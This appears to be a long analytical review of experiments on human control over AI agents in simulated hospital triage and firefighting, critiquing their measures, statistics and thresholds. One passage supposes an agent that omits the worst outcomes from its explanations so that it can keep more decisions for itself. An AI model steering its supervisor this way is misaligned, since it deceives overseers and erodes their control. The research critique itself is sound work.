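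The four statements on subjective control come from the eight that van der Waa and colleagues used in their interviews. The other four became a separate measure of moral load, the effort of considering and applying moral principles. These four statements cover feeling responsible for the patients, facing inconclusive guidelines, making choices one would be reluctant to make in real life, and feeling uncomfortable about some choices.

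### One patient, three scores

One patient listed in the appendix is a 62-year-old married nurse with moderate symptoms and low fitness. Suppose a participant has said that older people, women, married people and health workers should have priority, the team sends this patient to the ward, and the expert considered the ward the only acceptable placement for her.

| Measure | What the researchers compare the decision with | Result for sending her to the ward |
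|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | The participant's own view afterwards | A rating of how content the participant is with it |
| Normative control | The expert's judgement of her case | Compliant, so it raises the percentage |
| Moral control | The participant's stated priorities | 0, because a ward bed counts as unrelated to them |

Sending her to intensive care would have scored +1 for moral control and sending her home −1, and both would have broken the guidelines. The decision that suits her condition scores 0, even though the participant favours her on all four characteristics. The participant can score a point only by giving her a bed that a sicker patient may need.

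### What the measures showed

The researchers tested whether each measure differed between rounds by more than chance would explain. By convention, a difference is called significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the pattern has no effect (p < 0.05).

| Measure | Test across the rounds | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | χ²(3, N = 19) = 6.17, not significant | None reliable |
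| Contentment with decisions | χ²(3, N = 21) = 3.74, not significant | None reliable |
| Compliance with guidelines | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < 0.05 | Highest with dynamic task allocation, then decision support; supervised autonomy and the baseline did not differ reliably |
| Moral control | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = 0.09 | None reliable; all averages near zero |
| Moral load | χ²(3, N = 19) = 9.44, p < 0.05 | Lower under supervised autonomy than in any other round |
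| Surviving patients | F(3, 18) = 33.7, p < 0.01 | More with decision support and dynamic task allocation than in the other two rounds |

Over all rounds, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Participants also liked supervised autonomy least and found it the least believable form of collaboration. Van den Bosch and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both ratings, but their test statistics correspond to about 0.006 and 0.009, which are still significant at the usual threshold.

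For most measures with an overall effect, the researchers then compared every pair of rounds, but they report no correction for multiple tests. Running six tests per measure raises the risk of a false positive. Under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, dynamic task allocation still has significantly better compliance than each of the other rounds. The advantage of decision support over supervised autonomy (t(20) = 2.76) falls just short of significance.

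The survival figures come from a formula that estimates each patient's condition one simulated day after triage. Dynamic task allocation had the highest compliance, but the pairwise tests suggest that decision support saved the most patients. Its lead over dynamic task allocation (t(20) = 2.81) is not significant after the correction either. Decision support was also the pattern in which the agent showed statistics from other patients, which may have helped people choose treatments that worked in the simulation. The researchers also scored the survivors' health, but that average is hard to interpret because it rises when a team's sickest patients die.

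### More control without feeling it

Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that people who received advice from an agent or gave it tasks "felt more engaged, were able to exercise more control", but neither measure of subjective control showed a reliable difference between the patterns. In their conclusion, they call the measures of subjective control sensitive enough to detect differences, citing lower believability, engagement and moral load under supervised autonomy, though they list these three separately from subjective control in their methods section. They also write that people were more likely to be discontented with the decisions under supervised autonomy, but the test on contentment was not significant.

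Participants could decide or intervene in two of the patterns but not in supervised autonomy, because the researchers built the patterns that way. If "able to exercise more control" describes only this difference, it was true before anyone took part.

People may still feel more in control under some patterns than others, despite the null result. With 19 participants, the test could reliably detect only large differences, and the statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. The questions may also have missed what mattered. The professionals in the first study were uncomfortable with supervised autonomy mainly because they could not overrule the agent, and none of the four statements covers that. A participant with nothing to do may even find it easier to keep an overview, which would raise the control score in the round that offered the least control.

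Van den Bosch and colleagues noticed a problem of this kind after a reviewer's comment. Someone can agree that care was well distributed without having influenced the distribution. The researchers were also surprised that participants reported a good overview and little time pressure although they rated the task as difficult. They took the participants' average contentment score of 3.1 as a sign that participants felt in control. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, like the ratings of control, this score is almost exactly in the middle.

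The drop in moral load under supervised autonomy is also ambiguous, since the agent may have relieved participants of a burden or made them care less about the outcome. One of the four statements is "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients", so a participant who stops caring gets a lower moral load. The other three concern choices the participant made, and participants made none under supervised autonomy. The experimenter reported that several participants felt less involved in that round, and the professionals had also felt least responsible there. Some of the drop is therefore probably detachment, which is a bad sign for the tracing condition because it requires a person who accepts responsibility for what the agent does.

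### Following the rules without anyone in control

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams complied best when the human had the final say, either directly or by dividing the work. But compliance was lowest in the baseline, where only the human made decisions. If compliance measured control, people would have had the least control in the condition where they made every decision themselves.

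Inexperience may explain part of this, since the baseline came first, but workload may explain more. People working alone had to read every card while the waiting room filled up, whereas an agent that takes over some patients leaves them more time for the rest. Baseline participants had complete authority but too little ability to use it, which breaks the rule that ability should match authority. Compliance also depends on medical knowledge and the difficulty of the cases.

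A team can also follow the rules when its supervisor contributes nothing. The researchers gave their agents algorithms for applying the guidelines. If an agent applied the guidelines perfectly, a supervisor who accepted all its advice without reading the patient cards would get a perfect score for normative control, as would one who did nothing during supervised autonomy. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that compliance is "a weak measure", because a team may comply by coincidence, but argue that systematic and sustained compliance usually does demonstrate control.

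That argument is sound for a team that would break the rules if left alone, but much weaker for an agent with the rules built in, which complies systematically whatever the supervisor does. To credit the supervisor, we would need to know how the agent would have treated the same patients by itself. The supervised autonomy round comes close to showing this, but it used different patients. For dynamic task allocation, the study reports one percentage for the whole team. The high score may come from good decisions by the human, good decisions by the agent or a sensible division of tasks between them.

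### Breaking a guideline to save a bed

Low compliance is just as hard to interpret. The expert judged each patient separately and did not know how many beds were free, so a team that sends a severely ill patient to the ward because intensive care is full gets the same mark as one that does so by mistake.

This limits the highest possible score for reasons unrelated to control. Suppose intensive care is the only acceptable option for seven patients in a series, and none of the three beds becomes free. At least four decisions will break the guidelines, so the best possible score is 12 out of 16, or 75%. With five such patients, it is 14 out of 16, or 88%. Since every pattern had its own series, two patterns could differ by this much even if their supervisors were equally good. The limit also means that a score of 54% may be better than it looks.

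Some violations may show more control than compliance would. The guidelines entitle a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to intensive care, though the patient might survive on the ward. A participant who expects worse cases may send this patient to the ward to keep the intensive care bed free. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that many participants looked ahead in this way and achieved higher compliance for the group by relaxing the rules for individuals.

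Their scoring makes this hard to believe, at least in simple cases. Suppose one intensive care bed is left, the fit patient is waiting and a sicker one will arrive soon. Whether the participant fills the bed now or saves it, one patient goes to the ward, which counts as one violation. Saving the bed for the sicker patient may save a life, but it doesn't improve the compliance score. If no sicker patient arrives, the cautious participant has a violation that the rule-follower avoids.

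Later in the same paper, Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that their design cannot determine whether participants used the strategy, or whether it worked. They suggest having more than one expert judge each decision, taking into account the beds and the patients waiting. This would take more work, because participants chose the order in which they saw patients and so faced different situations. But without that context, the measure penalises the kind of judgement for which people want a human in charge, because participants were told to look beyond the individual patient and do good for as many people as possible, while the expert marked decisions one patient at a time.

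### Why the questions about personal values failed

Moral control averaged −0.02 in the baseline, 0.12 with decision support, −0.22 with dynamic task allocation and −0.14 with supervised autonomy. Together, these averages did not differ reliably from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that the values they measured did not influence the triage decisions.

The researchers considered several explanations. Participants may have had no moral beliefs about characteristics such as marital status. The patient cards, with an artificial photograph and a short life story, may have been too abstract to stir the emotions that moral judgement draws on. The researchers were most convinced that the questions were too shallow, because asking people directly whether age should count does not make them reflect. They suggest using dialogue or concrete situations in which people show their values by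 choosing.

Research on public attitudes supports this suggestion. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, 763 members of the British public chose between pairs of patients and showed clear preferences in every scenario. In three of four scenarios about survival, a large majority gave treatment to the patient with the better chance. When the chances were 49% and 51%, about half preferred to toss a coin. For people who answer like this, the importance of survival chances depends on how large the difference is, which a question with the options "more" and "less" cannot record. Social characteristics also matter to people. In *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024) had 2,296 lay participants judge 19 hypothetical triage scenarios and found open discrimination and favouritism towards people's own groups.

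Better questions would not have been enough, because the scoring was also flawed. Van den Bosch and colleagues wanted to know how social characteristics should affect the choice between patients who are medically equal. But they scored all 16 decisions against participants' answers, including the many decisions that medical need settles. For example, if a participant favours married people, correctly sending a mildly ill married patient home counts as a violation of that participant's values.

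A participant who used their values exactly as intended would apply them only to break ties. If three ties occurred and the favoured patient got the intensive care bed each time, the participant would score three points. If the other 13 decisions followed medical need and averaged zero, the final score would be 3/16, or about 0.19. Perfect moral control would then produce a score much like the researchers' results.

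In the supervised autonomy round, the agent made every decision with a formula that contained the participant's own answers, so the average score should have been positive if the measure worked. It was slightly negative. The published spread of the scores is also puzzling. For decision support, the standard deviation is 0.98 on a scale from −1 to +1, which would require about half the participants to score close to +1 on nearly every patient and the other half close to −1. Either the published figures are for something else or they contain an error.

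The formula was a revised version of the earlier scoring rule. It started with 1 to 3 points for symptoms, then added up to one point for high priority or subtracted up to one for low priority. A total of 3 or more meant intensive care, 2 or more meant the ward, and less than 2 meant home. The formula also mishandled one possible answer. If a participant said that age should play no role, the agent defaulted to the guidelines, which favour younger patients.

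Suppose a participant wants none of the four characteristics to count, and a moderately ill patient is 70, with average fitness and no medical job. The base score is 2, but the agent deducts 0.1 for age and sends the patient home with a score of 1.9, even if a ward bed is free. Without the deduction, the patient would go to the ward, so age decides the case even though the participant said it should not matter.

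Many people may hold that view. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, lay participants strongly rejected two principles based explicitly on age, even after long reflection and discussion. For them, "age should play no role" is a moral position. The agent treated the same answer as missing information to fill in from the guidelines. This is defensible because participants had agreed to follow the guidelines where they applied. But it puts the agent under the control of whoever wrote the guidelines, and it is misleading to call the agent's formula a model of the participant's personal values.

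The formula lowers a moderately or severely ill patient's level of care after any deduction, however small, but raises it only if the patient has the maximum on all five characteristics. This may be one reason supervised autonomy did badly on compliance and survival. With a better formula, the same pattern might have done better without giving the supervisor more control.

### An agent with a bias

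The three measures describe what happened with agents that the researchers meant to be helpful. A more direct test is to give people an agent with a known fault and see whether it affects their decisions. Birgit van der Stigchel did this in the same testbed for a master's thesis in artificial intelligence, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, supervised by van den Bosch and van Diggelen, among others. Participants triaged patients with decision support from either a biased or an unbiased agent, and neither agent explained its advice.

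Participants made every decision themselves, but they did not resist or compensate for the bias, and their triage was biased. In the journal article that followed, van der Stigchel and colleagues more cautiously present the result as exploratory.

This design avoids the main weakness of normative control, which is that compliance with the guidelines can be high because the agent is good. A supervisor who neutralises a bad agent must be contributing something. A failure to correct a bias is harder to interpret. The supervisor may not have noticed the bias, may have noticed it but trusted the agent more than themselves, or may have shared it. Only the last is compatible with control, and telling the three apart requires knowing how the same people decide without advice.

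*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* compared decisions made with and without AI advice in mental health emergencies. Its 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts showed no bias without advice, but biased recommendations led both groups to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Prejudice the participants already held cannot explain this result, so it is stronger evidence than the triage study that advice can override people's own judgement.

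Bias in triage may be harder to catch than this. Where the guidelines leave a choice open, an agent can always favor the same kind of patient without breaking a rule, so compliance would stay high. The supervisor might also feel in control, as the professionals did when they changed their decisions to match the advice of ten lay people. Only a working measure of moral control would reveal the bias, and the one used in the study did not work.

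*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments with a simulated medical classification task. People who had worked with a biased AI system made more errors than people who had worked alone, and they kept making them after the AI's help stopped. If triage works the same way, participants who do several rounds in a row may repeat one agent's errors when they work with the next. Randomizing the order of the patterns spreads this effect across them but does not remove it.

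A warning about errors may make people more critical of AI advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports further experiments with a fictitious diagnosis task, in which people adopted less of an AI system's bias when they had been alerted to its errors. Van den Bosch and colleagues told participants before the decision support round that the advice might contain errors and inconsistencies. Everyone received this warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it made anyone more critical.

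## Firefighting with an agent that decides who decides

Under dynamic task allocation, the agents in the triage tasks recognised a moral decision when patients had similar scores or beds were short. A firefighting agent needs another way to recognise one, because those signals are absent in a burning building and whether to send firefighters in is a moral decision even when there is only one victim.

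In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman gave an agent formulas for predicting moral sensitivity, a rating of how strongly a situation bears on people's welfare, rights or values. The agent hands a decision to the supervisor if the predicted rating exceeds a fixed allocation threshold, and otherwise decides by itself. The supervisor can reallocate a decision by taking it from the agent or giving it to the agent. The researchers tested how supervisors respond to a lower or higher threshold and to different explanations of the agent's allocations.

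### A burning office floor

The task is modelled on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its own robot. Its setting is a two-dimensional grid world, built in MATRX, that contains 14 offices, a safe zone, fires and victims. The agent moves to the nearest unexplored office and detects victims and flames only from one grid cell away. It can bring mildly injured victims to safety, but critically injured victims need firefighters.

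The building can burn for 150 minutes before it collapses. Six seconds of real time count as one minute, so a task lasts at most 15 real minutes. The screen shows six features of the situation: the minutes left before collapse, the temperature relative to a safety threshold, the number of victims, how fast the smoke is spreading, whether anyone has found the source of the fire, and whether a victim is near it.

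Four kinds of decision come up.

| Decision | When it comes up | Features that predict its moral sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | Four times, 20 minutes apart | Victims, minutes to collapse, whether the source is known |
| Extinguish the fire or evacuate first | When the agent finds mildly injured victims in a burning office | Number of victims, speed of the smoke, whether the source is known |
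| Send in firefighters to find the source | Once, after 30 minutes | Victims, minutes to collapse, temperature |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim | When the agent finds such a victim | Minutes to collapse, temperature, distance between victim and source |

If the team extinguishes first, iron sometimes falls from the roof and blocks the exit. If it evacuates first, the fire sometimes spreads. The temperature rises above the safety threshold with 50 minutes left. It drops back below it with 25 minutes left, but only if the agent has put out more than 80% of the fires.

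The simulated firefighters always turn back when conditions are too dangerous, so a participant can waste their time but cannot get them killed. This removes part of what makes the decision so hard in a real fire.

### From survey answers to a prediction

Firefighters first named the features they considered most important for each kind of decision. The researchers then gave 54 people a survey with two versions of each decision. The respondents rated how morally sensitive each situation was, from 0 to 6, and described what changes to it would alter their rating. This produced 1,153 data points. For each kind of decision, the researchers fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from the features. They dropped one feature, how long the fire had been burning, because it did not predict the ratings significantly.

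For the rescue of a critically injured victim, the equation is:

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the minutes left before collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. M rises by half a point for every ten minutes that pass, and by almost two points if the temperature is above the threshold.

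The survey also asked how comfortable respondents would feel if the robot made the decision, on a scale from −3 to +3. Comfort fell as sensitivity rose, and the fitted line crossed zero at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated this as the appropriate threshold and built two agents, a less autonomous one with a threshold of 3.5 and a more autonomous one with a threshold of 5.0.

The three rescues below show the difference. The victim is far from the source in all three, and in the first, a temperature close to the safety threshold is treated as below it.

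| Minutes to collapse | Temperature | Predicted sensitivity | Less autonomous agent (3.5) | More autonomous agent (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Below the threshold | 6.47 − 4.00 − 1.91 = 0.56 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | Above the threshold | 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | Above the threshold | 6.47 − 1.00 = 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

If the victim in the third rescue were next to the source, the prediction would drop to 4.99 and the more autonomous agent would make the decision itself. The researchers do not explain why being near the source should make a rescue less sensitive. Respondents may have felt such a victim left them less of a choice. When the temperature is below the safety threshold, the prediction cannot exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous agent never hands over such a rescue, even if the building is about to collapse.

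The equation for switching tactics depends mostly on whether anyone is inside. It starts at 0.37 and adds 4.63 for one victim, 4.65 for several and 3.74 if the number is unknown. The other features add less than a point. By these weights, the more autonomous agent hands over the decision when someone is known to be inside but keeps it when the number of people is unknown. A fire commander might want the opposite, since an unknown number could mean that the office is full.

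### How much weight the formulas can bear

The weights are less certain than the 1,153 data points suggest. If all 54 respondents rated all eight descriptions, they gave 432 direct ratings, and well over half of the data must come from alternatives they imagined. The survey's questions favoured alternatives near the ends of the scale. For example, it asked people who had rated a situation below 2 when they would have rated it above 4. Their answers are good evidence of which features matter, but weaker evidence of how much each feature matters.

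Both descriptions of the rescue gave the building 30 minutes before collapse, so the weight for time is based entirely on imagined changes. Yet the agent applies it from 150 minutes down. With more than about 91 minutes left and a safe temperature, the equation gives a negative sensitivity, which is not on the scale. This doesn't affect the allocation, because the agent would keep such a decision anyway, but it shows how far the equation extrapolates beyond the situations people rated.

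A deeper problem is that moral sensitivity measures only how much is at stake, while a moral decision is also one that rules do not settle. The rescue equation gives its highest scores when the temperature is above the safety threshold, but under the guidelines, firefighters should generally stay out in those situations. An agent that allocates decisions by sensitivity can therefore hand a human a grave decision with a clear answer and keep a less serious one that the guidelines leave open.

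Verhagen and colleagues wanted a model of moral sensitivity that they could use to vary the agent's autonomy and generate explanations, so they aimed for one that was reasonable and easy to interpret rather than the best possible. The formulas are good enough for that purpose, but a fire service would need better ones.

### Two agents and three explanations

The researchers recruited 72 participants from their university and personal contacts, and 68 of them were under 35. Every participant supervised both agents, one in each of two buildings. The agents followed the same fixed rules and differed only in their thresholds. The researchers varied the order of the agents, the order of the buildings, and which agent was called Brutus and which Titus.

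Each participant received one of three kinds of explanation throughout. All three covered the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group got no further information.

The second group also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers calculated the contributions with SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the features. If the average were 3.6, a prediction of 4.47 might consist of 3.6, plus 0.9 for the temperature, plus 0.1 for the distance, minus 0.13 for the time left.

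The third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. The researchers had written these by hand before the experiment, using what they knew about the tasks. They made the display look as much like the feature chart as possible, so the layout is unlikely to explain a difference between these two groups.

### Trust and agreement

The less autonomous agent handed 70.62% of decisions to the participants, while the more autonomous agent handed over 18.58%. Verhagen and colleagues compared participants' trust and agreement across the two agents and the three explanations. One trust questionnaire covered the agent's ability, with words such as "capable" and "reliable", and the other covered its moral character, with words such as "ethical" and "sincere".

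| Measure | Less autonomous compared with more autonomous agent | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 against 5.65, not significant | None found |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 against 5.44, p < 0.005 | None found |
| Agreement with allocations, by questionnaire | Higher, p < 0.01 | None found |
| Share of allocations that participants left unchanged | Higher, p < 0.0001 | Lower with consequences than with either other explanation, p < 0.05 |

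Participants trusted both agents a good deal, and those interviewed mostly said this was why they did not intervene. Their trust was reasonable, since both agents followed the firefighting guidelines as far as possible and most participants rescued every victim. The number of rescues did not differ between agents or explanations. Because the results were so close to the maximum, the experiment cannot show which division of decisions saves more people.

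The last row of the table exaggerates the disagreement with the more autonomous agent, because that agent keeps more decisions that a supervisor can take back. Suppose a supervisor takes back one in five of the decisions an agent keeps and never hands any of their own to the agent. The less autonomous agent keeps about 29% of decisions, so the supervisor changes 6% of its allocations. The more autonomous agent keeps about 81%, so the supervisor changes 16%. Measured agreement is therefore 94% with the first agent and 84% with the second, although the supervisor treats both alike.

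The questionnaire does not have this problem, and participants reported less agreement with the more autonomous agent there too, so some of the disagreement is probably real. The difference in moral trust is consistent with this, though it is only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

### Half the participants noticed no difference

Only 38 of the 72 participants (53%) noticed a difference between the agents, although one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. The published statistics imply about 1,900 decisions in total, or roughly 13 per participant in each building. A typical participant therefore received about nine decisions from one agent and two or three from the other.

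Participants may have failed to tell the agents apart for innocent reasons. The buildings also differed, the participants were busy, and the researchers asked an open question after both tasks were over. A supervisor can also know who is making each decision at the time without keeping count. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require compatible mental models of who does what, and participants who could not tell these agents apart had at best a vague idea of their own role. If a fire service raised the threshold in a software update, its supervisors could lose most of their moral decisions to the agent, and many might not notice.

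It also weakens the conclusion by Verhagen and colleagues that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. Of the 38 who noticed a difference, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either agent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time. The moral trust and agreement scores include all 72 participants and are better evidence that people responded to the difference, even if many could not name it.

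### Why consequences made people step in

Participants who saw possible consequences took back more decisions from the agents than would be expected if the explanation made no difference, while those who got no further information took back fewer. The association between explanation and behaviour is weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). Its p-value is under 0.0001, but the test treats all decisions as independent, although each participant made many. The comparison of participants' individual agreement rates avoids this problem and still shows a difference, with less certainty.

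With the more autonomous agent, the group that saw consequences took back a growing share of decisions once predicted sensitivity exceeded 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups. This pattern is suggestive, but the researchers read it from a graph without testing it, and each point represents only about 25 decisions. Sensitivity also rises with time in the rescue equation, so the most sensitive rescues come late in the task, when participants may behave differently for other reasons.

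Verhagen and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it. A list of consequences shows people the possible outcomes before they decide, and it may also remind them of their duty to prevent harm. A feature chart explains how the agent arrived at 4.47, but a supervisor can understand the chart perfectly and still not think about the victim who will be trapped if the exit is blocked.

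This is a plausible account of why the chart did so little. It also fits the triage experiment, in which professionals hardly used the lists of features they received. But the interviews with 22 participants only partly support it. Participants gave human control and responsibility as a reason for taking back decisions five times in the group that saw consequences, four times in the group that saw the chart, and never in the group that got no further information. If the chart also made people think of their responsibility, a reminder alone cannot explain why only the group that saw consequences intervened more.

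One participant who had seen consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". That is a reason to act on the predicted sensitivity, which all three groups could see.

Describing the consequences may have worked because it taught participants more about the simulation. The researchers knew that extinguishing first could block the exit and that evacuating first could let the fire spread. Participants who read these warnings may have felt better able to decide. In a real fire, the agent would have to predict the consequences itself and could be wrong.

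A list of harms can also make people uneasy about leaving a decision to a machine, whether or not they would decide better themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group only a reminder that they are responsible and another group a list of consequences that are sometimes false. If the reminder worked just as well, that would support the responsibility explanation. If people took back just as many decisions after false warnings, the warnings would be making them intervene more without making them better supervisors.

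It is also unclear whether the extra interventions were improvements. They did not change the number of rescues, and the explanations had no significant effect on a control score that combined five measures. An agent that chooses which consequences to list could also steer its supervisor, much as biased advice did in the triage tasks. For instance, it could keep more decisions for itself by leaving out the worst outcomes.

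### Other explanations in the student studies

In 2024, several bachelor's students at Delft, supervised by Verhagen and Tielman, tried other explanations in the same firefighting task. Each student compared two groups of about 20 people. Most of the results were null, but groups this small can't rule out an effect.

*The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024) added contrastive explanations to the feature chart. The program searched for the smallest set of changes, such as a lower temperature, that would have led to the opposite allocation, and showed these changes to the participant. Trust in the robot's ability rose from 5.38 to 5.82 (p = 0.029). Moral trust, satisfaction with the explanations and the rate of disagreement did not change significantly.

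In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024), participants who read the feature contributions as text had more trust on average than those who saw a chart. But the text group was also better educated and more inclined to trust technology from the start. The figures for the chart group, including attitudes to risk, are nearly identical in the theses by Pietroianu and Wu, so both seem to have used the same 20 people. If those 20 were unusually distrustful, that alone would have made each thesis's alternative to the chart look better.

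Two other changes made no significant difference. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024) showed the charts only on request, and *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision & Trust in Agent* (Pandeva) tested global explanations, which describe how an agent works in general. In both studies, trust was already high with the ordinary charts, which left little room for improvement. None of these four studies tested consequences, so they neither confirm nor contradict the larger experiment's main finding.

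### Comfort as a basis for the threshold

The threshold of 4.2 marks where the 54 survey respondents would, on average, start to feel uncomfortable with the robot deciding. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that this is subjective, but point out that there is no objective answer to when a machine should hand over a moral decision. They argue that human judgement is a better basis for the threshold than an arbitrary number. People are also unlikely to accept an agent that makes decisions they do not want it to make.

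When the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source, a rescue reaches a sensitivity of 4.2 with about 45 minutes left and 5.0 with about 29 minutes left. If the agent finds a victim in the 16 minutes between, the choice of sensitivity threshold alone determines whether it or a human decides to send in firefighters.

The survey asked only about the machine, which is the main weakness of using comfort to decide when to hand a decision to a human. Someone uneasy about a robot deciding whether to risk firefighters' lives may be just as uneasy about a stressed supervisor deciding in a few seconds. Handing over the decision makes sense if the human is the better or more legitimate choice, and the survey did not ask respondents to compare the two.

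People's comfort with a robot can also change while the robot stays the same. They may get used to it and begin to accept decisions that once worried them. A threshold based on their comfort would then rise, and the robot would make more moral decisions without getting better at them. The threshold could also fall after a widely reported accident, even one involving a different machine.

An average also hides disagreement. If respondents' answers were spread evenly around the average, about half of them would be uncomfortable at 4.2, and some well below it. The triage agents used the supervisor's own answers, though crudely. The firefighting agent uses the average of 54 other people's answers, so it may track their reasons instead of the supervisor's. Letting supervisors set their own thresholds would bring the agent closer to the tracking condition, although a fire service might reasonably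 object to a robot that behaves differently from shift to shift.

A better survey question might be whether commanders would be willing to answer for a decision if the robot made it. Their answers would still be judgements, but they would come from people who hold the responsibility and know what can go wrong. The question would also be closer to the tracing condition. Commanders might set different thresholds for different kinds of decision, while the present agents use one threshold for all four.

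Verhagen and colleagues note that participants who saw consequences began taking back more decisions at around 4.2, where other people's comfort had turned negative in the survey. This is weak support for the threshold, because it happened in only one of the three groups and in the untested graph.

### From the grid world to a physical robot

The survey respondents had to imagine a robot making decisions, and people may judge a robot differently once they work with it. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The dissertation reprints the grid-world experiment and then moves to a small physical robot, which searched rooms made of moving boxes for waste bins with sad faces. A blurred camera image simulated smoke.

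In the new system, TEAMS, the robot proposes three places to go next, explains the choice with a map and a chart, and drives to the one the operator picks. The operator also marks doors, victims and obstacles. TEAMS does not allocate decisions between the robot and the operator. Verhagen designed it this way after firefighters said they preferred active, explicit human control to a fully autonomous robot. They wanted decision support, and their most pressing need was help with navigation.

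Four people tried both TEAMS and ordinary remote control. They appreciated TEAMS and crashed less often with it, but they explored fewer rooms (a median of 37.5% against 87.5%) and found fewer victims. Another 26 people watched videos of both systems and judged TEAMS worse on workload, situation awareness and ease of use. A firefighting expert who saw the same videos agreed with the four users, but wanted the option to take full manual control when none of the three suggestions was good enough.

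Verhagen concludes that lay people's reactions to videos are a poor guide to what working with a robot is like. With four users and one expert, the evidence is only suggestive, and the users' enthusiasm did not help them find more victims. But it is a reason to be cautious about a threshold based on written descriptions, which are even further from the experience than a video. The grid world could help, because people could supervise the agent there before researchers ask how comfortable they are with its decisions.

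The testbed is public, and others can already change the explanations and the agent's autonomy, but the roles are still fixed, so the human always supervises the agent. Verhagen proposes comparing the present arrangement with one in which humans allocate moral decisions, and testing such systems with firefighters in realistic conditions. The dissertation rejects the goal of a robot that decides by itself whom to rescue, even if it could meet the tracking and tracing conditions, and recommends leaving moral decisions to humans, with explanations from the agent.

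The dissertation also states that responsible teamwork "requires agents to explain potential consequences", which is a stronger claim than the experiment can support. Participants intervened somewhat more often when the agent explained consequences, but people who knew how the simulation worked had written those explanations, and the agents were already doing well. A stronger test would use an agent that sometimes misjudges how morally sensitive a situation is, and record whether its explanations help supervisors take back the right decisions.

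## Combining five measures into one score for control

The firefighting experiment measured control as well as trust and agreement. It scored each supervisor's control over each agent from 0 to 100%, based on what the supervisor felt, knew and did. The average was 46.90% with the more autonomous agent and 50.58% with the less autonomous one. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* concludes from this that people have more control over an agent that makes fewer decisions itself.

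The method began as a way to judge automated cars, and several of its steps changed meaning on the way to the burning office.

### A cascade of ratings for automated cars

Researchers at Delft devised the method for automated driving and called it an evaluation cascade. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, divided the car and its driver into core components, so that manufacturers and licensing authorities could follow the chain of control through them. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain how the cascade turns the tracing condition into a number. Evaluators rate four aspects from 0 to 5:

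- how far anyone exerts operational control
- how involved a human is
- how well that person understands the system and can use it
- how well that person understands their moral responsibility for it

The evaluators rate everyone who might be in control, such as the driver and the designer, on each aspect and keep the highest rating for each. The lowest of these ratings is the final score. For a car that either a human or its automation can drive, the scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score was 2 out of 5. The evaluators could easily establish who was operating the car, but it was much less clear that anyone understood the car's effects or their own responsibility for them.

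Keeping the lowest rating suits the tracing condition, because a driver's strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for not knowing what the car will do. Keeping the highest rating across people suits it less well. Suppose an engineer gets 5 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, while the driver gets 1 and 5. The cascade records a 5 for both aspects, so the final score can be 5 even though neither person meets the condition. Taking each person's lowest rating first, and then the highest of those, would give a score of 1.

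Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, treat control as "a ratio rather than in binary terms". Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the cascade's result a qualitative evaluation score, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good.

### What five experts made of it

Before running the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts how to measure control over a firefighting robot. All five had published on meaningful human control; two were computer scientists, and the others came from engineering, law and human factors. In an online discussion of about 90 minutes, the researchers showed the experts six deliberately provocative statements. One was that a cut-off on the final cascade score would be a good way to decide whether tracing is sufficient.

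Most of the experts found the cascade valuable, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing. But they all rejected the cut-off. The ratings are subjective, so a cut-off would be inaccurate, and designers should aim for the highest possible score instead of stopping at a minimum. One expert objected that a cut-off is "a way of automating the decision", when the cascade should inform a human judgement, and another questioned whether researchers need to quantify control at all. Two said that control is a matter of degree, and the others seemed to agree.

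The experts also wanted to see the separate ratings, because a single number doesn't show where the problem lies. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of an overloaded operator with running scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced operator with 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the worse final score but may be easier to help, because they may lack only the ability to interact with the robot, and the last 0 may just repeat the one before it. The inexperienced operator may be weak at understanding the robot, interacting with it and recognising their own responsibility.

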